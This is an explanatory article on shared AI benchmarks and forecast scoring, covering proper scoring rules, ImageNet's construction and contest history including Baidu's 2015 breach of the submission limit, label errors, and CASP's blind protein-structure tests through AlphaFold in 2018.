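# Community-built benchmarks as standard tests for AI: ImageNet, CASP, GLUE and a shared suite for forecasting

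## What a shared benchmark is and how forecasts are scored

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a fixed task, with data and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems. Every system attempts the same problem and gets a mark on the same scale, so an outsider can check a claim that one method beats another. Benchmarks are central to machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Their use in the field spread in the late 1980s.

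ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, became the standard test for image recognition. CASP, a recurring blind test that began in 1994, became the standard for protein structure prediction, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, became the standard for language understanding. Forecasting, or giving probabilities for real future events, has no test of comparable standing, although people and AI systems now compete in several. The way people build and run shared tests partly explains why some became standards and whether forecasting could have one too. Scoring matters too, because grading a probability is different from marking a photo label right or wrong.

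### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a task, a dataset split into a training part and a test part, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the entries. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, has all four. The task is to identify which digit, zero to nine, a small image shows. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the metric is the share of test images that a program gets wrong (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021, *fairness and machine learning*). Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept the leaderboard on a personal website for some years. In February 1999, the error rates on it ranged from 12.0% for the simplest method down to 0.7%.

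In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) also require that a community of researchers has adopted a benchmark as its shared framework for comparison. Getting rival researchers to use a dataset and metric is harder than publishing them.

A benchmark needs a held-out test set, which is a set of examples whose answers the organisers hide from competitors and use only for scoring. Suppose a program only stores all 60,000 training images with their labels. It would score 100% on those images by looking up the labels, but it would have to guess at new digits and would be right about one time in ten. Only images it hasn't stored can distinguish it from a program that can read digits.

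Answers can also leak through the scores. If a competitor submits 1,000 sets of random guesses to a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, the best set will get about 66 right by luck, but it will get only about 50 right on 100 fresh questions. The competitor never saw an answer but used the scores to pick the best set. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) quotes a 1973 warning by Duda and Hart against this practice, which they called "training on the testing data".

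A test set can reliably score many models if researchers fix the models in advance. When *k* such models are scored on *n* test examples, the largest gap between measured and true error grows only as the square root of log(*k*)/*n*. For 10,000 test images, the standard bound (at 95% confidence) is about 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.3 points for a thousand. This bound no longer holds once researchers use the last score to design the next model, as they usually do. Contest organisers therefore often hold back a second test set. In the Netflix Prize, a film-recommendation contest that began in 2006, the company kept about three million ratings secret, using half for the running leaderboard and the other half only to pick the winner.

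Most benchmarks have had no such protection, and researchers run tens of thousands of evaluations on popular test sets. The benchmarks have still held up better than the theory would predict. Barocas and colleagues report that models which did better on old image test sets also did better on newly collected ones, even though all their scores fell. Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and concludes that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another but absolute scores do not.

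A benchmark suite is several benchmarks that organisers run and report together, often with one combined score. An influential early suite was for computer hardware. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recount that buyers in the late 1980s had to choose among many makes of machine, and each vendor published whatever figures it chose. SPEC, founded in 1988, got vendors to run the same collection of programs and report the geometric mean of the speed-ups over a reference machine, so that speed-ups of 2 and 8 average to 4. The single number made comparison easy, and a buyer who cared about one kind of work could still look up the separate results. But Hardt points out that adding weak models to popular language suites can change the order of the strongest ones, because the combined ranking depends on which other models are included.

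### From punch cards to the common task framework

The first machine learning benchmark came about more or less by accident. Around 1960 several American laboratories were trying to get computers to read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs designed a scanner to compare the methods fairly. They had 50 people write the 26 capital letters and ten digits, and stored the 1,800 characters on punch cards, each as a 12-by-12 grid of black or white cells.

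Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) recounts that Highleyman and Kamentsky got 19.6% when they ran the method on the data on their own cards. Bledsoe asked for the cards and received them by post. He trained on the characters of 40 writers and tested on those of the other ten, which may be the first split of this kind on record. After tuning, he still got about 60% wrong. He blamed the shortage of data and guessed that good performance might need a thousand alphabets. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation then used the same split and reduced the error to 41.7%.

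The difference between 78.4% and 19.6% does not prove the original claim false, because the two figures came from different handwriting and Bledsoe's own tuning roughly doubled the second. The meaningful comparison was between Bledsoe's 60% and Chow's 41.7%, which was possible only because both used the same cards and the same split.

Highleyman offered copies to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. He called the data an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". There may have been fewer than twenty copies, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. By 1963 he had left the field, and few people remembered the data when benchmarks came back a quarter of a century later.

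They came back because of money. During the 1960s DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. The results fell far short of the promises, and in the 1970s the funding dried up. John Pierce of Bell Labs wrote that AI researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Kenneth Church, who was a graduate student in the late 1970s, recalls that researchers did the damage by declaring, in each new proposal, that the problems in the last one were solved and promising something harder. When Church was about to publish on part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on) in 1988, colleagues told him that tagging and the rest of syntax were already solved.

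Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, found a way to restart the funding in 1986. His speech programme used what later writers call the common task framework, in which all teams share a task and training data, and a neutral party scores them on hidden data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, did the scoring. One early product was TIMIT, released on CD-ROM in December 1988. It contains about five hours of speech from 630 speakers, each reading ten sentences, and came already divided into training and test parts.

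The framework was meant to stop researchers from overclaiming and to help funders tell when they did. Church called Wayne's programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof". A programme manager with no knowledge of acoustics could look at an error rate and see whether it had fallen since last year. At first, some officials doubted that measuring a hopeless technology would improve it, and researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. Then researchers who had objected to two official evaluations a year found that they could use the tests themselves, and began running them every hour.

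It is harder to say how much the framework contributed to later progress in speech recognition. Wayne himself co-wrote a history of the programmes with the linguist Mark Liberman, and the summary published by the AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, also lists strong multiyear funding, growing datasets and faster computers among the causes. The change in researchers' habits is clearer. Church and Hestness note that evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later. They also complain that publication has come to depend more on numbers than on insight, and that leaderboards rarely show error bars, so readers cannot tell a real lead from noise.

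### Contamination and saturation

Contamination means that test questions or answers reach a model before the test, usually through its training data. In Wayne's day this took carelessness or cheating. Today it can happen without anyone intending it, because language models learn from huge collections of web text and test questions are on the web. Orr and Kang mention one widely used training collection that included test examples from GLUE.

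In a milder form of this problem, one model may have trained on a lot of material that resembles the test while its rival has not, even if neither has seen the test items. Hardt compares them to two students, only one of whom has crammed for the exam, and suggests giving every model the same task-specific training just before the test, so that differences in preparation no longer affect their scores. This works only if the tester can retrain the models. Outsiders can't retrain many commercial models, so to test those they have to use questions that did not exist when the training ended.

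A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. The top accuracy on MNIST is about 99.87%, or 13 errors in 10,000. The test can't show whether a system with 17 errors is worse or just unlucky.

An easy test can mislead long before that point. In LeCun's 1999 table, the best neural network had an error rate of 0.7% and the best support vector machine, a rival technique, had 0.8%. Barocas and colleagues cite such near-ties on digit recognition as one reason interest in neural networks dwindled in the 1990s. Neural networks later proved clearly superior on harder benchmarks such as ImageNet.

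### Questions, resolutions and scores

A forecasting question is about something that has not happened yet, and it is worded precisely enough for the outcome to be judged later. For example, "Will the first official US unemployment rate for March 2027 be above 5.0%?" specifies the figure, the threshold and the date, and the word "first" excludes later revisions. "Will unemployment be high next year?" is too vague. The resolution is the ruling on how the question turned out, based on criteria the organisers set in advance.

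The answers to such questions do not need to be kept secret, because they do not exist when the forecasts are submitted. But the organisers must wait for the events, and they can use each question only once, because the answer is on the web afterwards.

The forecaster replies with a probability, and one outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong. Weather forecasters met this problem first. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau noted in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that meteorologists had been arguing about how to verify forecasts for over half a century. His remedy is still the usual one. For yes-or-no questions, code the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract it from the stated probability and square the result. The Brier score is the average over all questions:

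Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the forecast, *o* the outcome and *N* the number of questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure, and some forecasting studies still use it.)

A forecast of 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. If the true chance is 70%, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who exaggerates and says 90% scores 0.01 or 0.81, and the expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, for a true chance *p* and a stated probability *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

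Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, as they do here. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper, including one that scores the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.42 under that rule, while a forecast of 100% has a better one, 0.30. A benchmark that used it would reward competitors for overstating their confidence.

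The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so again lower is better. In the same example, the honest 70% has an expected score of 0.61 and the exaggerated 90% has 0.76. The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster says 99% and the event fails to happen, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic score is 4.6. For a forecast of 100%, the logarithmic score would be infinite, so organisers who use it have to decide how to treat a competitor who makes even one such mistake.

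A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasters the best expected score, but it doesn't ensure that they rank first. On that single question, the forecaster who says 90% beats the one who honestly says 70% whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. It takes about 84 such questions, all independent, before the honest forecaster's expected lead of 0.04 in average score is twice its standard error. Real questions are seldom independent. If one of twenty questions about the same war surprises forecasters, the others will tend to surprise them too. A contest with few questions and a prize for first place therefore rewards forecasts more extreme than forecasters believe, whatever the scoring rule.

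Calibration is only one part of forecasting skill. Forecasters are calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.21. A second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.09, because the Brier score also rewards distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

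The term *p*(1 − *p*) has no close counterpart in image recognition, where a perfect reader of clean digits would make no errors, so everyone knows the best possible score. In forecasting, the best possible score depends on how predictable the events are, which nobody knows beforehand. The Fragile Families Challenge, which ended in 2017, ran into this problem. Hundreds of researchers submitted thousands of models to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction, from data collected on 4,242 American families between a child's birth and age nine. The winning models did hardly better than a simple baseline. The methods may have been poor, the sample may have been too small, or lives may be that unpredictable six years ahead. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the first two explanations must be ruled out before anyone can conclude the third. Success is hard to interpret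 for the same reason. When the best forecasters stop improving, they may have reached the limit of what anyone could know, or they may all be missing the same thing.

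## ImageNet: one image collection, a yearly contest and the turn to neural networks

Image recognition is easier to score than forecasting, because people mostly agree on what a picture shows. The difficulty is getting people to label enough pictures. In 2010 the leading test for recognising objects in photographs, PASCAL VOC, had fewer than 20,000 images and only 20 categories, such as "dog" and "sofa". ImageNet's creators wanted to cover most nouns in English.

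"ImageNet" can mean either the full image collection or the data for a yearly contest. A Princeton University group presented the collection in 2009, and it grew to 14 million images. The contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, ran from 2010 to 2017 and covered 1,000 categories. Barocas and colleagues note in *Datasets*, a chapter of their textbook, that practitioners who say "ImageNet" usually mean the contest data from 2012.

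### Building the collection

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, a lecture on machine learning benchmarks, Schmidt traces ImageNet to Fei-Fei Li, who became an assistant professor at Princeton in 2007. Li reasoned that people recognize thousands of kinds of objects by sight, so a program with similar abilities would need a dataset that covered a similar range.

Princeton was also the home of WordNet, a database that groups English words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a tree. For example, "husky" comes under "working dog", then "dog", then "canine", and so on up to "mammal". WordNet has about 80,000 noun groups, and in *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to find 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of them. Labeling pictures by meaning instead of by word removed an ambiguity in earlier collections, where "bank" could stand for a riverside or a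 financial institution.

The team first sent the words for each category to several image search engines. Only about one result in ten matched the category, so the team needed more than 10,000 results per category on average. To get past the engines' limits on results, it added words from higher up the tree ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

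People then had to remove the nine in ten candidate pictures that didn't show the right category. The team hired them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures with a definition of the category, and marked the pictures that matched it. Workers make mistakes, and they disagree more about some categories than others, so "Burmese cat" needed more votes per picture than "cat". For each category, the team first had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures, and used the results to estimate how likely a picture was to match the category given its votes. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until this probability passed a set threshold.

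A separate group of people checked a sample of categories and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labelled. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part over the years, according to *Datasets*. The 2009 version had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and by August 2014 there were 14.2 million in 21,841. Deng and colleagues had hoped to reach 50 million images within two years.

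The US National Science Foundation, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo funded the project's senior researchers.

### From collection to contest

To turn the ImageNet collection into a benchmark, the organisers had to fix the categories, hide some answers and agree on a score. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how they did it.

The organizers chose 1,000 categories, none of which contained another, so "dog" could not be an option alongside "husky". The first list was a random draw from ImageNet, excluding anything too obscure. In 2011 they replaced 321 categories, including "New Zealand beach", partly because the contest now required programs to locate the object in the picture. In 2012 they swapped in 90 dog breeds to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart, and they did not change the list after that.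 The final list is lopsided, with about 120 breeds of dog and only three categories of people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver).

From 2012 on, the contest used 1,281,167 training images from the collection. The organisers gathered another 150,000 images from outside the published collection. They released 50,000 of these with labels as a validation set, which teams could use to tune their programs, and the other 100,000 without labels as the test set. Teams ran their programs on the test images and sent the answers to a server, which scored them. The contest applied the common task framework on a much larger scale than before.

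Much of the ImageNet contest's design came from PASCAL VOC, which had run since 2005 and whose organisers helped run the ImageNet contest in its first three years. ImageNet copied the yearly cycle ending in a workshop, the scoring of object detection (finding and outlining every object of certain kinds), and later the separate rankings for teams that trained on outside data. It also copied a rule that each team could submit up to five entries, but they had to be different algorithms, not one algorithm with different settings. The PASCAL VOC organisers had learned from experience to hide the test labels. In a passage that Schmidt quotes, they recall that they released the labels in 2005, and that some researchers then tried many settings on the test images and reported only the best results.

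University researchers ran the contest, first at Stanford and, from September 2014, at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Both universities sponsored it, as did Google and Facebook. The chip maker NVIDIA lent participants computing power in 2014 and, with IBM, again in 2015. Google also competed, and its team won the classification task in 2014. Because the labels were hidden and the scoring was automatic, a sponsor had little room to influence the result.

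ImageNet's 2014 rules allowed teams to submit a "closed" entry and disclose nothing beyond an abstract. The organisers wanted more industrial teams to take part, but they gave "open" entries more time at the workshop to encourage teams to publish.

### Top-5 error and the jump of 2012

Each test image has one label, although many photographs show several things. If a picture contains a strawberry and an apple and its label is "strawberry", a program that answers "apple" has not really made a mistake. The contest therefore allowed five guesses per image:

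Top-5 error = (1/*N*) × Σ *e*

where *N* is the number of test images, and *e* is 0 for an image if any of the five guesses matches its label and 1 if none does. Random guessing gives an error of 99.5%. (One entry in 2014 scored exactly that.) The organisers also tried top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, and a score with smaller penalties for near misses, such as confusing two breeds of dog. All three put the entries in the same order, so from 2012 they used only the simplest.

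The table gives each year's winning error, taken from Russakovsky and colleagues and from the organisers' final overview, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017). Figures up to 2014 are for teams that used only the training data provided.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Entries, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 35 |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | 25.8% | 15 |
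| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 29 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 81 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 123 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 157 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 172 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% | 115 |

The early contests were small, with eleven teams in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012. Nearly all the strong entries worked in two stages. A program first extracted features that researchers had designed by hand, such as the directions of edges around a point, and a fairly simple learning method then sorted the images by those features.

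In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto did without the first stage. Their program, now known as AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network, a design whose basic idea dated from the 1980s. Such a network passes an image through many layers of small filters, with each layer working on the output of the one before. It learns the filters from the training images. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, and the team trained it on graphics processors, chips made for video games that also suit this kind of arithmetic. Schmidt lists half a dozen further tricks that each improved accuracy by up to two percentage points, and says that Krizhevsky tuned the network on ImageNet for a year.

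AlexNet's error rate in the 2012 contest is often given as 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. That comparison slightly favors AlexNet, because the 15.3% comes from a version also trained on extra ImageNet pictures. With the provided data alone, its error rate was 16.4%, still almost ten points below the runner-up's. By comparison, the winning error rate had fallen by about two and a half points the year before, and less than one point separated second place from fourth in 2012. The gap is also too large to be due to chance, since the 99.9% confidence interval for AlexNet on the 100,000 test images runs from 16.0% to 16.8%.

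Other teams quickly switched to convolutional networks. In 2013, 24 teams entered, more than in the first three years combined, and the vast majority used these networks. By 2014 almost all did. The contest tested the method publicly, and sceptics could not easily dismiss the results, though *Academic competitions* (2023), a review of such contests, treats the contest as a catalyst for the new networks and not their cause.

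ResNet's result in 2015 led to claims that computers now saw better than people, because its error rate was below the usual figure for human error on this test, about 5%. That figure comes from one person, one of two volunteers who labelled test images for Russakovsky and colleagues. For each image, the volunteers picked five of the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures of each category to guide them. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong, while GoogLeNet got 6.8% wrong on the same images. The second practised on only 100 and got 12.0% wrong on a smaller sample.

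In 37% of the first volunteer's errors, the volunteer confused similar things, mostly animals such as breeds of dog, and in another 24% did not realise that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet made more errors on small or thin objects and on photos with filters, which caused the volunteer little trouble. At least one volunteer was right on all but 2.4% of the 204 images that both labelled. So the "human level" that ResNet passed was the score of a single well-practised volunteer on a task that included naming about 120 breeds of dog.

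### The Baidu case

Between contests, researchers could send answers to the scoring server no more than twice a week. In May 2015 the organisers announced that a group had got round this limit by using several accounts. Two weeks later they identified the group as Baidu, a Chinese internet company.

According to the second notice from ImageNet (2015), a Baidu team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 over five days in March. The submission limit would have allowed about 48 in the whole period. During that time, the team also published a paper claiming a top-5 error of 4.58%.

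The organisers objected that reusing the test set allowed the team to report whichever of many similar versions scored best, partly by luck, and to use the scores to decide what to try next.

On 100,000 images, luck will typically shift the score of a program with a true error of 5% by about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 equally good programs each had independent luck, the best scorer would look about 0.19 points better than it was. The real gain from luck would be smaller, because versions of the same program share most of their mistakes. But the margins at the top were also small, and in 2017 the winner beat the runner-up by 0.23 points.

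The organisers told Baidu that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for what he called a mistake and added a note to the paper. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, a blog post by dswalter, quotes an earlier response in which Wu said the team had understood the limit to apply to each person. Under that interpretation, the team would have needed 30 people to justify its 30 accounts.

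The rule's obvious weakness was that it worked only if the server could link accounts that belonged together. The organisers took more than five months to notice the breach. The sanction was a request, and it worked because Baidu cared about its standing with other researchers.

### A fresh test set

Baidu's 200 submissions were few compared with the number of tests the whole field was running legitimately. Most papers reported accuracy on the 50,000 validation images instead of the hidden test set. The validation labels were public, so nobody could limit how often researchers checked their programs against them. After years of this, much of the apparent progress might have been overfitting, meaning that researchers had adapted their programs to those particular images.

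Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building a new validation set, following the original method as closely as they could. They used similar searches to find pictures that users had uploaded to the photo site Flickr at around the same time as the originals. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each picture, using the original instructions. The team mixed in some of the old validation images to measure how often workers accepted them. They then picked new images with a similar acceptance rate, ten for each category, and removed any wrong labels by hand. They ran dozens of published programs on the resulting 10,000 images.

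Every program did worse. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most of them, and the best one dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. By top-5 accuracy it dropped from 96% to 90%, which the team equates to about five years of progress. But the order hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on the old images and 64th on the new ones. A straight line describes the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

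The slope tests whether researchers had been fitting their programs to the old images. If they had, later programs would have had more of this false progress than earlier ones, so their gains would have shrunk on new images and the slope would have been below 1. Instead, each one-point gain on the old images came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues blame the fall mainly on slightly harder pictures. They made two more test sets from the same pool, using images that more workers had accepted. On the set where workers accepted each image 85% of the time on average, accuracy was only about 3 points below that on the original test set. On the set with a 93% average, it was 2 points above. All three new sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them, about as much as among all the convolutional networks since AlexNet. Accuracy on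 ImageNet therefore depends heavily on how the organisers chose the pictures, which is another reason to be careful when comparing it with human performance.

The experiment does not completely rule out that reusing the test set inflated scores. If reuse had raised every program's score by the same amount, the slope would look the same, and Recht and colleagues say that only images drawn from the original pool and kept hidden could settle this. Still, Schmidt, who worked on the study, cites similar findings for 120 Kaggle contests and for the MNIST digits. He also searched for a documented case of such overfitting on PASCAL VOC and found none. One possible explanation is that the programs resemble one another and make many of the same mistakes, so luck has less influence on which one scores best.

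The limit on submissions still serves a purpose. The ranking held across programs whose accuracy ranged from 21% to 83%, but it was less stable at the top, where the program that had been first fell to third and the one that had been fourth rose to first. Baidu was competing over differences as small as those between the top programs. Reusing the test set seems to do little damage to judgments of whether a field is making progress, but more to decisions about which of two near-equal systems deserves first place.

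### Wrong labels and offensive categories

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in the validation set, had crowd workers review the flagged images, and estimated that about 6% of the set's labels were wrong.

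Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Russakovsky and colleagues treated pictures with several objects as a separate problem, whereas Northcutt and colleagues also counted images in which workers saw both the labelled object and another one from the list. The collection includes such pictures because workers were asked only whether a picture contained, say, a strawberry, and not what else was in it. These flaws mattered little when the best programs had an error of 28%, but once the winning error was near 2%, flawed labels could account for a good part of what remained.

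The full collection had a worse problem with its categories for people, which came from WordNet. Some were slurs or insults, and many others described things that no photograph can show, such as being a philanthropist. In September 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford drew wide attention to this with ImageNet Roulette, a website that applied these categories to pictures visitors uploaded.

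ImageNet's own researchers had been reviewing the same categories. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including Li, Deng and Russakovsky, judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories of people offensive or potentially offensive. ImageNet withdrew them, along with about 600,000 images. The team thought that only 158 of the other 1,239 were suitable for pictures. The removal hardly affected the benchmark, because the contest data included only three categories of people, all harmless. But the offensive categories had been public for about ten years, and the quality checks, which tested only whether a picture matched its category, had not caught them.

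### After the contest

The organisers ended the contest with a workshop, ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), and passed the tasks on to Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. By then classification was nearly saturated, and the number of teams had fallen from 84 to 28 in a year. The harder tasks still had room for improvement. In object detection, the best score rose from 0.66 to 0.73 in the final year, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

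Researchers who invent a new kind of network still use the contest data to compare it with older ones, nearly all of which have an ImageNet score. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026), for example, uses the 1,000-category data for its large-scale experiments. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) calls ImageNet's job as a benchmark "essentially done", which is fair if the job is to find out which laboratory has the best image recognition. Training a network for the test has also become much cheaper. Schmidt puts the cost at up to $30,000 for the big networks that followed AlexNet, and later about $100 for a ResNet.

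The training images also have a use largely unrelated to ranking. Engineers who have only a few pictures, of a rare plant disease for instance, can first train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it. *Datasets* describes this as the usual way the contest data are used in real applications.

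## CASP: blind tests of protein structure prediction since 1994

In CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, teams make blind predictions, submitting them before the correct answer is public. Its organisers therefore have less to keep secret than ImageNet's, who had to hide their test labels and enforce rules on the use of the scoring server. A forecasting contest works the same way as CASP, except that its answers come from events rather than laboratories.

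A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which determines what the protein can do. Biologists can easily read the amino acid sequence from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment is much harder and can take years for a single protein. Researchers have therefore tried since the 1960s to compute the shape from the sequence.

By the early 1990s some researchers thought they were close to being able to predict protein structures, but their methods worked much less well in practice. Some of the reported successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the researchers already knew the structure they were predicting (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*). In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and several colleagues set up CASP to test the methods on structures that nobody could look up. In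 *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, Chen quotes Moult as wanting to advance the field and "not to be a policeman".

### One round, step by step

CASP runs a round every two years. Each round begins when laboratories that are about to solve a protein structure offer it as a target. They can do this through a web form or by ticking a box when they deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of such structures. They must keep the data out of papers, preprints and conference talks until the modelling is over. In return, CASP (2026) invites them to co-author papers in a special journal issue. In 2024, 56 research groups from 15 countries supplied the targets.

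From about May to July, the organisers publish the amino acid sequences, a few each working day. Anyone may take part. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, automatic prediction servers usually get 72 hours per target, and teams that want to use their own judgment get two weeks. Each team may submit up to five models, which are proposed sets of positions for the atoms.

Many proteins work in complexes of several chains. The organisers first collect models of these complexes without revealing how many copies of each chain they contain, then reveal the numbers and collect models again. Biologists often don't know these numbers in advance, so the first stage is closer to ordinary research.

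CASP publishes the scores only shortly before its conference and uses different proteins in the next round, so a team can't tune its program against a running score the way Baidu did with ImageNet. CASP also discourages the same people from registering several groups.

After the modelling season, independent assessors compare the models with the experimental structures. These experts may not compete in the part of CASP they judge. Each category has its own assessors, who see group numbers instead of names, and competitors may not contact them directly. The assessors start from the previous round's criteria but can add their own measures. Where possible, they also apply the old criteria so that readers can tell a real improvement from a change in the scoring.

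Each team must also submit an abstract describing its method. According to CASP's timetable, a team that doesn't will get "no recognition by the assessors and no talk at the conference". In November the organisers invite talks from the groups with the most accurate models and those with the most interesting methods. The assessors and leading teams then publish papers in the journal *Proteins*. There is no prize money, so a team that doesn't disclose its method gives up most of what it could win.

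An abstract may contain little detail, though. When Lupas and colleagues wrote about the winner of the 2020 round, they had to rely on the team's conference talk and the opinions of other experts, because the team did not publish its full method until later in 2021, in *Nature*.

### The GDT_TS score

CASP's best-known score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score", which it introduced in its third round. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and measures how far each amino acid is from its correct position, using one particular carbon atom in each. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-millionth of a millimetre. Neighbouring amino acids in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart. The score is the average of four percentages:

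GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å of their correct position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on.

Suppose the errors in a chain of ten amino acids are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 3, 3.5, 6 and 12 Å. Four are within 1 Å, six within 2 Å, eight within 4 Å and nine within 8 Å. The score is the average of the four percentages, (40 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 67.5.

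An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation, is the square root of the average squared error. For this chain it is 4.6 Å. If the last amino acid were 30 Å out of place instead of 12, the deviation would more than double, to 9.8 Å, while GDT_TS would stay at 67.5. A misplaced end can thus make a mostly correct model look bad on the older measure, while GDT_TS still reflects the parts that are right.

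A random model scores about 20 to 30, and a score of around 50 means the overall fold is right. Lupas and colleagues put the threshold for experimental accuracy above 95, while *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, by the organisers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2023), puts it at about 90. Experiments also contain errors, so a model that scored 100 would have reproduced those errors too.

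### From random guesses to AlphaFold

In the first round, the only approach that worked with some reliability was to use a related protein of known structure as a template. Predictions for the hardest targets, which had no detectable template, were essentially random. Results had improved a little by the second round, in 1996. One assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed", but the *New York Times* still ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0".

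Over the next three rounds, better search tools found more distant relatives to use as templates, which helped with targets of medium difficulty. Methods based on the physics of folding worked for some small proteins but not for large ones. From the fifth round in 2002 until the twelfth in 2016, overall progress largely stopped, and some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem. Moult thinks those rounds were still useful because they showed that favourite methods were "duds" that the field would otherwise have pursued for years.

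Researchers made progress by using evidence from evolution. Related proteins in different species have slightly different sequences. If two positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one has to fit the other. Researchers had tried to use this from CASP's early days, but their statistical methods couldn't separate direct contacts from indirect links until better ones arrived around 2010. By 2017 neural networks were extracting good contact maps from the sequences and turning those maps into estimates of the distances between positions.

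In 2018 the leading groups used convolutional networks, the design that had won ImageNet, to predict the distances. The GDT_TS of the best models for hard targets rose from about 40 to over 60. The top group was a newcomer, DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its program AlphaFold had an unusually large lead over the runner-up but produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. Academic groups used similar methods and were not far behind.

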